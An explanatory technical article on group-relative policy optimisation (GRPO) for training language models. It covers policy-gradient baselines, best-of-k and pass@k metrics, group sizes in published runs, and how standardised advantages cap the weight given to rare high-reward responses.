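# How GRPO treats high-reward outliers when each prompt has few rollouts, and the estimators proposed for the upper tail

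## Background: rollouts, rewards and choosing the best of several responses

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. For each training prompt, the model writes a small group of responses, often 8 or 16, and a program or a second model scores them. GRPO then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

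People who use a trained model often sample far more responses per prompt than were sampled in training. They may draw hundreds and keep the one with the highest score, so they care about the quality of the best response. A model can have a good average score and still almost never write an excellent response. Several research groups have argued that training on the average gives too little weight to rare, very good responses, and have proposed other ways of turning scores into training updates. GRPO and its proposed replacements share the same basic mathematics, which needs only elementary probability and a little calculus.

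### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its chosen tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy and written π(y | x), which is the probability of response y to prompt x. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's parameters, θ. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, and a group is the set of G rollouts for one prompt in one training step.

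Some methods treat each token as a separate decision. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the entire response as one decision, because the score arrives only once the response is complete. The derivations below take the same approach.

The score is the reward, R(x, y). It may come from a checker, which compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs a program against tests, and usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model. This is a separate neural network, trained on pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred, that scores any response on a continuous scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this signal "at best a proxy" for what people want. Checkers can give continuous rewards too. In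 an experiment from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the model rewrote slow programs. A rewrite that failed a test received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speedup over the original.

### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. The expected reward of one response is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

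where the sum runs over every possible response. To raise J, training moves the parameters a small step along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J grows fastest. The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. But ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), by the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and substituting this gives

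∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so a few rollouts are enough for an unbiased estimate. The REINFORCE estimator multiplies each rollout's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, then averages the results. Each rollout moves the parameters in the direction that makes that rollout more likely, in proportion to its reward.

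The estimate is noisy. If all rewards lie near 10, every rollout pushes hard in its own favour, and the small differences that matter drown in the chance of which responses came up. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. As long as b does not depend on the response, the average stays the same, because

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

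A toy policy with one parameter θ and two possible responses shows how a baseline affects the noise in the gradient estimate. The first response has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and reward 11, and the second has probability 1 − p and reward 10. At p = ½, the gradients of the two log-probabilities are +½ and −½. Without a baseline, a single rollout gives an estimate of either 5.5 or −5. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but half the time the step goes the wrong way. With a baseline of 10.5, the first response gives 0.5 × ½ = 0.25 and the second gives (−0.5) × (−½) = 0.25, so the variance falls from about 27.6 to zero. The variance never reaches zero with real policies, and a badly chosen baseline can increase it (a baseline of 100 would give −44.5 or 45), but a baseline close to the typical reward for the prompt usually reduces it a great deal.

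The difference R − b, called the advantage, multiplies a rollout's gradient. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A group of rollouts can supply the baseline without extra sampling. Ahmadian and colleagues score each rollout against the average reward of the others in its group. The rollout's own reward doesn't affect that average, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. With any baseline that is independent of the rollout's own reward, the updates still perform gradient ascent on the expected reward of a single response.

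### The distribution of rewards on one prompt

If the policy answers the same prompt many times, the rewards will vary. The reward distribution describes how often each value occurs. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) defines this distribution separately for each prompt and each state of the policy, since training changes the policy at every step.

A quantile is a point that cuts this distribution at a given share: 90% of rollouts earn no more than the 90% quantile. The upper tail is the part above some high quantile. Another way to describe the same distribution is the tail-probability curve,

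p(τ) = the probability that one rollout earns more than τ.

The curve falls, or stays level, as the threshold τ rises. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the area under it equals the expected reward. A rollout with reward r exceeds every threshold from 0 up to r and none beyond, so the total length of the thresholds it exceeds is exactly r. Averaging over rollouts gives

E[R] = ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 0.2 with probability 50%, 0.6 with probability 40% and 1.0 with probability 10%. Its mean reward is 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.44. The curve p(τ) is 1 for thresholds below 0.2, 0.5 from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.1 from 0.6 to 1. The area under the curve is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.44, which equals the mean. The part of the curve above 0.6, which reflects the 10% chance of earning 1.0, adds only 0.04 to that total.

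### Best-of-k and pass@k

Best-of-k, which some papers write max@k, is the expected highest reward among k independent rollouts. For pass/fail rewards it becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. If one rollout succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@128 of 99.9%.

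In practice p is unknown. The obvious estimate puts the observed success rate into the formula, and it comes out too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The formula curves downwards in p for k above 1, so overestimates of p raise the result by less than equally large underestimates lower it. The standard remedy is to draw n rollouts, with n at least k, count the c successes, and compute the share of all possible subsets of size k that contain a success:

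1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten rollouts and k = 5, this gives 0.5, where the plug-in formula gives 0.41.

For continuous rewards the same reasoning applies at each threshold separately. The best of k rollouts exceeds τ unless all k fall at or below it, which has probability (1 − p(τ))^k. For rewards between 0 and 1, then,

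best-of-k = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p(τ))^k] dτ.

At k = 1 this is the expected reward. As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 wherever p(τ) is above zero, so even values of τ where p(τ) is small count almost fully. The policy with a mean of 0.44 has a best-of-8 of 0.83, of which the rare full marks contribute 0.23. A policy that always earned exactly 0.44 would have the same mean, but its best-of-8 would also be 0.44.

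Two policies with the same mean reward can differ in the expected reward of their best response. If their rewards are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the policy with the larger standard deviation has the higher expected maximum whenever more than one response is drawn. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected maximum of a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as 0 for one draw, 1.4236 for eight and 2.5946 for 128. For any other Gaussian, the expected maximum is the mean plus the standard deviation times the corresponding value.

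| Reward distribution | Best of 1 | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy: mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 5.00 | 6.42 | 7.59 |
| Wide policy: mean 5, standard deviation 2 | 5.00 | 7.85 | 10.19 |

Training that looks only at expected reward does not favor either policy. A single rollout exceeds a reward of 8 about 6.7% of the time under the wide policy, against 0.13% under the narrow one. Even if the wide policy's mean reward were one point lower, at 4, its best response would still have a higher expected reward than the narrow policy's when each is sampled four or more times.

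The gains also slow down, so going from 8 samples to 128 adds less than going from 1 to 8. A common approximation for the expected maximum of k standard Gaussian draws, √(2 ln k), grows with k in roughly the right way but is much too high at these sample sizes. For 50 draws it gives 2.80, whereas DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, put the true value at 2.25.

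### Small groups in training, many samples in use

If users want the best of many responses, training could sample groups as large as the deployment budget N, the number of responses per prompt when the model is in use, but the main obstacle is the compute this would take. The number of rollouts in a training run is the number of prompts per step times the rollouts per prompt times the number of steps. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on safety classification, used 128 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each in its GRPO runs, or 2,048 rollouts per step. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each. Groups of 512 would raise the first paper's total to 65,536 rollouts per step, or limit each step to four prompts if the total stayed at 2,048.

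Training on few prompts is a disadvantage because the model has to do well on prompts it has never seen. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error that comes from limited sampling. If every rollout takes the same amount of compute, the bound is lowest with one rollout per prompt and as many prompts as possible. Further rollouts on the same prompt take somewhat less compute, since the model can reuse its processing of the prompt text, and this raises the optimal number of rollouts per prompt. The result is more useful for explaining why small groups are attractive than for predicting the best group size, because the bound is conservative and a method that compares responses within a group needs at least two of them.

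In experiments, the best group size depended on the compute budget, the difficulty of the problems and the measure of success. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with pass/fail rewards and groups of 8 to 2,048. The best group size grew with the total budget and then levelled off. On mathematics problems that the untrained model solved 30–60% of the time, it levelled off at 512. On problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 ended with a lower average reward than smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that large groups spend many rollouts on problems that still yield no success to learn from, while smaller groups leave compute for more update steps. On the hard problems, larger groups improved the chance that at least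 one of four responses was right more than the chance that all four were. A small group is therefore a sensible choice under a limited budget, but less suitable for someone who cares about the best response.

Someone using the model faces no such trade-off between prompts, because they have one problem and can sample as many responses to it as the answer is worth. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model solved 15.9% of the software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts. Such gains depend on recognising the good response. On tasks without an automatic check, choosing by majority vote or by reward model stopped improving beyond several hundred samples. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that the responses must also differ enough for further samples to bring something new.

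The two budgets can therefore differ greatly. Li and colleagues trained with groups of 16, 32 and 64 and measured the best of up to 512 responses. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained their program-rewriting model with groups of 16 and measured the best of 1,024. A kind of response that the policy produces 1% of the time appears in 15% of groups of 16, but in more than 99% of groups of 512.

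## How GRPO computes advantages from a small group

A natural baseline for a prompt is the current policy's average reward on it. Before GRPO, developers often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates this average with a second neural network, the value model. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), in which Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek gave two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict the reward at every token, which is hard to learn to do accurately because the reward usually arrives only after the last one. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

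DeepSeek then used GRPO to train its reasoning models, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One training step

A step starts with a batch of prompts and a frozen copy of the policy, the old policy π_old. For each prompt x, the old policy writes G responses, y₁ to y_G, and a checker or reward model gives them rewards R₁ to R_G. The training program computes the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards,

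μ = (1/G) Σ Rᵢ and σ = √[(1/G) Σ (Rᵢ − μ)²],

and from these the advantage of each response:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

GRPO gives every token of response i the same advantage, Aᵢ. A single reward per response doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it, so training makes a correct line in a failed solution less likely along with the mistake.

The program then adjusts the parameters θ to increase the objective

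J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ( min{ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ} − β Dᵢₜ ) ].

The symbols mean the following:

- E is the average over prompts and over the groups that the old policy samples.
- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and t counts through them.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, given the prompt and the preceding tokens.
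- clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) equals ρᵢₜ inside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the nearer end of the interval otherwise.
- Dᵢₜ is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.
- ε and β are constants that the developer chooses.

The ratio ρᵢₜ matters when developers make several updates with one batch, which they often do because rollouts take a lot of compute. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 8,192 responses at a time, and the training program split them into 16 parts and made one update with each. By the last update, the policy being trained differed from the one that had written the responses. At the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of ρᵢₜ Aᵢ is Aᵢ times the gradient of the token's log-probability. Apart from the division by length, this is the ordinary policy gradient.

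Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. The clipped term's gradient becomes zero once the probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. Developers choose very different limits. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, which allows an elevenfold increase in probability and doesn't limit decreases.

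The penalty compares the token's probability under the two policies:

Dᵢₜ = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1.

The penalty is zero when the probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If the tokens come from the current policy, the ratio π_ref/π_θ averages 1, so the first and last terms cancel on average and the average penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The weight β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

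Some developers leave the penalty out. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is still accurate, and that a rule-based checker doesn't have this limitation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained without the penalty and made only one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the objective reduced to REINFORCE with standardised rewards. Such a run keeps only GRPO's method of computing advantages.

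### Group sizes in published runs

The original experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and most later runs have used fewer. Groups of 16 are common. *DeepSeek-R1* used them with 32 questions per step, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used them for its 32-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also used groups of 16, as did *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which trained an olympiad proof-writing model on 128 problems per step. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) used groups of 8, and *RynnBrain* (2026), which trained models for physical tasks, used groups of 5.

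Developers also trade group size against the number of prompts. *ZGCM-1* (2026) used 24 problems with 16 responses each in one set of experiments and 384 problems with 8 each in another. *Tmax* (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal, using a related loss. With 256 responses per batch in both cases, groups of 32 made training reward less likely to collapse than groups of 8 did.

### Advantages for pass/fail rewards

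With pass/fail rewards, the advantages depend only on how many of the G responses succeed. If c succeed, the mean is c/G. The c successes lie 1 − c/G above it and the G − c failures lie c/G below it, so the standard deviation is √(c(G − c))/G. A success therefore gets

(1 − c/G) / (√(c(G − c))/G) = (G − c)/√(c(G − c)) = √((G − c)/c),

and a failure gets −√(c/(G − c)). For a group of eight, the values are as follows. The last two columns give the advantages without the division by σ.

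| Successes out of 8 | Success, standardised | Failure, standardised | Success, mean only | Failure, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.250 | −0.750 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
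| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

(Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the variance makes the standardised values about 6% smaller.)

In a group of eight with one success, the success gets an advantage seven times as large as each failure's and opposite in sign, so the advantages sum to zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use this balance to write the update in terms of the average log-probability gradient of the successes minus that of the failures. At the first update, and leaving aside the division by length, the standardised update is σ times this difference. Without the division by σ, it is σ² times the difference. The multiplier is therefore largest for an evenly split group, at 0.5 with the division by σ and 0.25 without it, compared with 0.33 and 0.11 for a single success in eight.

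### Groups with identical rewards

If all rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so many programs, as in *RynnBrain*, add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and the advantages are then zero. Whether every response failed or every response succeeded, the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, and only the KL penalty can still affect it. When Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with GRPO on problems it could not solve, the reward part of the loss stayed at zero, and the penalty made the shortest responses collapse in length.

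If the success rate on a prompt is p, a group of G rollouts gives no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each problem over 64 attempts. On average, 44% of groups of 8 would give no signal, as would 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Their calculation assumes that the 11.2% of problems the model solved in all or none of its 64 attempts never give a signal. Some of these problems probably have a small chance of a different outcome, so a very large group might still produce one.

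A common response is dynamic sampling, which comes from a GRPO variant called DAPO. The training program discards groups with identical rewards and samples others until the batch is full. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes this as a condition on the objective that each group must contain at least one right response and at least one wrong one. *ZGCM-1* and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also use dynamic sampling. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* first restricted its training problems to those the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Dynamic sampling fills the batch with useful groups but requires extra rollouts. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with one adjustable parameter per prompt and groups of 8, it required 3.5 times as many rollouts.

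Continuous rewards seldom tie exactly, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify a trivial difference. Four rewards of 0.500 and four of 0.501 give advantages of −1 and +1, the same as four failures and four successes. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.0005 and +0.0005.

### What a small group does to the baseline

The average of a few rewards is a noisy estimate of the policy's expected reward. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, the mean of eight pass/fail rewards has a standard deviation of 0.18 around the true rate, compared with 0.06 for a group of 64. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline is independent of the response being scored, but the group mean includes that response's own reward.

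For the variant that subtracts the mean and stops there, mean-centred GRPO, the damage is slight. Let bᵢ be the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. Then μ = [Rᵢ + (G − 1) bᵢ]/G, and so

Rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

The last bracket is the unbiased leave-one-out advantage that Ahmadian and colleagues use in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The expected gradient of mean-centred GRPO is therefore (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, or 75% of it in a group of 4, 87.5% in a group of 8 and 98.4% in a group of 64. It points in the same direction as the true gradient, and multiplying the learning rate by G/(G − 1) reproduces RLOO exactly.

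This result still holds when some groups have identical rewards. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows why for pass/fail rewards. In mean-centred GRPO, the update from a group with c successes is c(G − c)/G² times the difference between successes and failures, so a group with identical rewards contributes nothing. The average of c(G − c)/G² over all groups, including those, is ((G − 1)/G) p(1 − p), and the expected difference is the gradient of p divided by p(1 − p). Their product is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of p, because the groups with both outcomes compensate for those that contribute nothing.

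A noisy baseline adds variance. With a leave-one-out baseline, the variance of an advantage is G/(G − 1) times the variance of the reward, where G is the group size. A group of two doubles the variance, but a group of eight adds only 14%.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, put these observations into a general theorem. Their starting point is that the leave-one-out gradient estimate is an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair (i, j) contributes

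½ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) (∇log π(yᵢ) − ∇log π(yⱼ)).

Each pair thus pushes the policy towards the response with the higher reward and away from the other. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and a classical decomposition splits it into three uncorrelated parts: the true gradient, the sampling error that would remain if the prompt's exact expected reward were the baseline, and a remainder due to estimating the baseline. If the rewards are bounded, the mean squared error is

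(error constant with the exact baseline)/G + a term of order 1/G².

As G grows, the second term becomes negligible and the group does as well as a perfect value model would. In that limit, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better, provided that the squared length of a response's log-probability gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. Zhou and colleagues support this assumption only indirectly, by citing the success of existing algorithms that use the expected reward as their baseline.

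In a test on 500 arithmetic problems with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and pass/fail rewards, the error at G = 8 was already close to that of the exact baseline, and at G = 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. The agreement at G = 8 may not hold for rewards with a wide range, such as program speedups, because the constant in the 1/G² term can be much larger. Even a precise estimate targets the expected reward rather than the highest reward among many responses.

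The same theorem yields a prediction about the group size G. With B prompts per step, the error bound has the form c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²), where c₁ reflects differences between prompts and c₃ reflects noise in the baseline. For a fixed number of rollouts M = BG, the bound becomes (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/M, which is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁) for any M.

The evidence for a universally optimal group size is weak. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Zhou and colleagues found that groups of 32 were best at four of five checkpoints, but most differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH problems, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest. They suspect that this shift comes from the limited supply of prompts, which the theory does not include. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared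 groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and also found that the best size grew with the compute budget, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' much larger study.

### The error from dividing by the standard deviation

The original, standardised form of GRPO has a further source of error because it estimates the divisor from the same few rewards. Zhou and colleagues show that its gradient is a U-statistic only in the limit of large groups. They also show that, with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts rather than the average success rate p, which changes the weight of easy and hard prompts. According to *SocialRL* (2026), the remaining error in small groups shrinks in proportion to 1/G once the overall scale is corrected.

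That error also varies between prompts. When G is 8, mean-centring alone shrinks the expected gradient by 12.5% on every prompt, which a higher learning rate can offset. Bay and Yearick calculated the corresponding shrinkage for standardised GRPO with pass/fail rewards and one parameter per prompt. With a group of 8, the expected update is 93% of its large-group value at a success rate of 50%, but only 54% at a success rate of 5%, so no single learning rate can correct both. Reaching 95% at the lower success rate would require a group of 69 responses.

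Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which response the training favours. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and a group contains two predictions, 0.90 and 0.99. The 0.99 prediction earns 0.10 more if the event happens and 2.30 less if it does not, so 0.90 earns more on average. After standardisation, however, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The 0.99 prediction gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time, so training pushes the model towards 0.99.

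The experiments show the same effect. On synthetic data, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with standardised GRPO and 0.002 without dividing by the standard deviation. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, with groups of 4, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The proportion of correct yes-or-no predictions barely differed, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

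### Dr. GRPO and the two meanings of "GRPO"

Liu and colleagues had proposed removing the divisor earlier in 2025, in a variant they called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They objected that dividing by σ gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rewards are the same. They also removed the factor 1/|yᵢ|, which spreads a response's advantage over its tokens. With that factor, a failure with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long and −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so long failures are penalized less per token. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every response.

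In their comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, standard GRPO kept lengthening responses after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Dr. GRPO made both changes at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing σ, and the other change more plausibly explains the effect on length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the changes one at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO. The gap is no larger than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs, so these short runs on a small model give little reason to prefer either form.

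Both forms are in current use. *Nemotron-Cascade* and *RynnBrain* divide by the standard deviation, while *Tmax* and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) only subtract the mean. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists two more methods that omit the divisor, GPG and AAPO.

Papers use the name "GRPO" differently. Bay and Yearick reserve it for the standardised form, whereas the main theorems of Zhou and colleagues concern a mean-centred "GRPO-type" estimator with no divisor. The difference matters most for claims about large rewards. Multiplying every reward in a group by ten multiplies the mean-centred advantages by ten but leaves the standardised ones unchanged. The group size caps the advantage of a single response only in the standardised form.

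## How much weight GRPO gives to a high reward it has sampled

GRPO's objective is expected reward, which depends on how high a score is but gives no extra weight to high scores that the policy rarely reaches. This is true of both forms of GRPO. The standardised form also divides by the group's standard deviation, which caps the advantage of any single response. Dropping the divisor removes the cap but doesn't change the objective, so giving rare high scores extra weight requires a separate change.

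### Expected reward gives every threshold the same weight

For rewards between 0 and 1, expected reward is the area under the tail-probability curve p(τ). Ramasubramanian and colleagues treat it as one member of a family of objectives,

J = ∫₀¹ φ(p(τ)) dτ,

where φ is an increasing function that converts the probability of exceeding a threshold into a value. (If rewards have another upper limit, the integral runs to that limit.) By the chain rule, the gradient is

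∇J = ∫₀¹ φ′(p(τ)) ∇p(τ) dτ.

Here ∇p(τ) is the direction that makes rewards above τ more likely, and φ′(p(τ)) is the weight of that threshold in the update. For expected reward, φ(p) = p and φ′ = 1 everywhere, so a threshold that the policy reaches once in a thousand rollouts gets the same weight as one it reaches every time. Best-of-k objectives and TailRL, derived in later sections, use a φ that is steeper where p is small.

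The policy in the earlier example earns 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. Moving one percentage point of probability from 0.6 to 1.0 raises the mean by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and so does moving one point from 0.2 to 0.6. But the first change raises best-of-8, the expected reward of the best of eight responses, by 0.0147, while the second raises it by only 0.0002, because eight responses almost always include one above 0.2 already.

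Equal weights also lead to slow progress at reward levels the policy rarely reaches, since ∇p(τ) is usually small when p(τ) is small. In a policy with one parameter θ and a success probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient of p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so the average step is about 250 times smaller at the lower rate. Yet for someone who draws 1,000 responses, an increase in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 86%.

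A reward contributes to the mean in proportion to its size. A rollout with a reward of 10 exceeds ten times as many thresholds as one with a reward of 1, and earning 10 on 1% of rollouts adds as much to the mean as earning 0.1 on every rollout.

### The ceiling on a standardised advantage

Standardised GRPO breaks this proportion. Let G − 1 rewards in a group equal a, and let the remaining reward equal a + d, with d > 0. The mean is a + d/G, so the outlier lies (G − 1)d/G above the mean and each of the others lies d/G below it. The variance is

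σ² = (1/G) [((G − 1)d/G)² + (G − 1)(d/G)²] = (G − 1)d²/G²,

which makes σ equal to d√(G − 1)/G. The outlier's advantage is then

A = [(G − 1)d/G] / [d√(G − 1)/G] = √(G − 1).

The gap d cancels. A reward that beats the others by 0.001 gets exactly the same advantage as one that beats them by 1,000.

No other set of rewards gives a higher value. In any group with unequal rewards, the standardised advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one advantage is A, the other G − 1 must sum to −A. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when they are all equal, at −A/(G − 1) each, and that sum is A²/(G − 1). Therefore

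G ≥ A² + A²/(G − 1) = A² G/(G − 1),

and so A² ≤ G − 1. Statisticians know this result as Samuelson's inequality. An advantage reaches the ceiling only when all the other rewards are equal.

Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the variance has a slightly lower ceiling, (G − 1)/√G.

| Group size G | Ceiling, √(G − 1) | Ceiling with the sample standard deviation, (G − 1)/√G | Each other response when one reaches √(G − 1) |
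|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.50 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 | −0.38 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 | −0.26 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 | −0.13 |

The maximum advantage, √(G − 1), grows with the group size G, but GRPO also averages the update over the group. An outlier with the maximum advantage therefore contributes √(G − 1)/G times its log-probability gradient to the prompt's update. This factor is 0.33 in a group of 8 and 0.12 in a group of 64.

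### Eight rewards, one of them high

In a group of eight responses with six rewards of 0, one of 1 and one of 10, the mean reward is 1.375 and the standard deviation is 3.28. The response with a reward of 10 has a standardised advantage of (10 − 1.375)/3.28 = 2.63, already within 1% of the ceiling. The response with a reward of 1 gets −0.11 and each 0 gets −0.42.

The next table varies the highest reward and keeps the other seven as they are.

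| Highest reward | Standardised: highest | Standardised: the 1 | Standardised: each 0 | Mean-centred: highest | Mean-centred: the 1 | Mean-centred: each 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.90 | −0.54 | 1.625 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 0.15 | −0.46 | 4.250 | 0.250 | −0.750 |
| 10 | 2.63 | −0.11 | −0.42 | 8.625 | −0.375 | −1.375 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −0.35 | −0.38 | 87.375 | −11.625 | −12.625 |

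Raising the highest reward from 10 to 100 increases its standardised advantage by only 0.01, while its mean-centred advantage rises tenfold. If a model is rewarded for speeding up programs by rewriting them, standardised GRPO would therefore reinforce a tenfold and a hundredfold speedup almost equally.

The response with a reward of 1 is the second best of the eight, yet both forms of GRPO make it less likely when the highest reward is 10 or 100, because its reward is then below the group mean. The divisor is positive, so it cannot change the sign of the advantage. If the best reward is t, the second best is s and all others are 0, the second best falls below the mean whenever t exceeds (G − 1)s, which is 7 in this group.

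Whether the negative sign is a mistake depends on the policy's true expected reward. If that is 1.375 on this prompt, a response with a reward of 1 is worse than average, and lowering its probability raises expected reward. But if the policy earns 10 only once in a thousand rollouts and 1 once in eight, its expected reward is about 0.135. The response with a reward of 1 should then have received a positive advantage, but the sampled 10 raised the group mean enough to make it negative.

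### The divisor acts on the whole group

Standardisation divides every advantage in a group by the same number, so the ratios between advantages don't change. In the example group, the advantage of the 10 is −23 times that of the 1, both before the division (8.625 against −0.375) and after it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues likewise note that, in the objective, GRPO's divisor rescales a prompt's update without changing the relative weights of the reward levels within that prompt. For a fixed σ, the divisor amounts to φ′ = 1/σ at every threshold.

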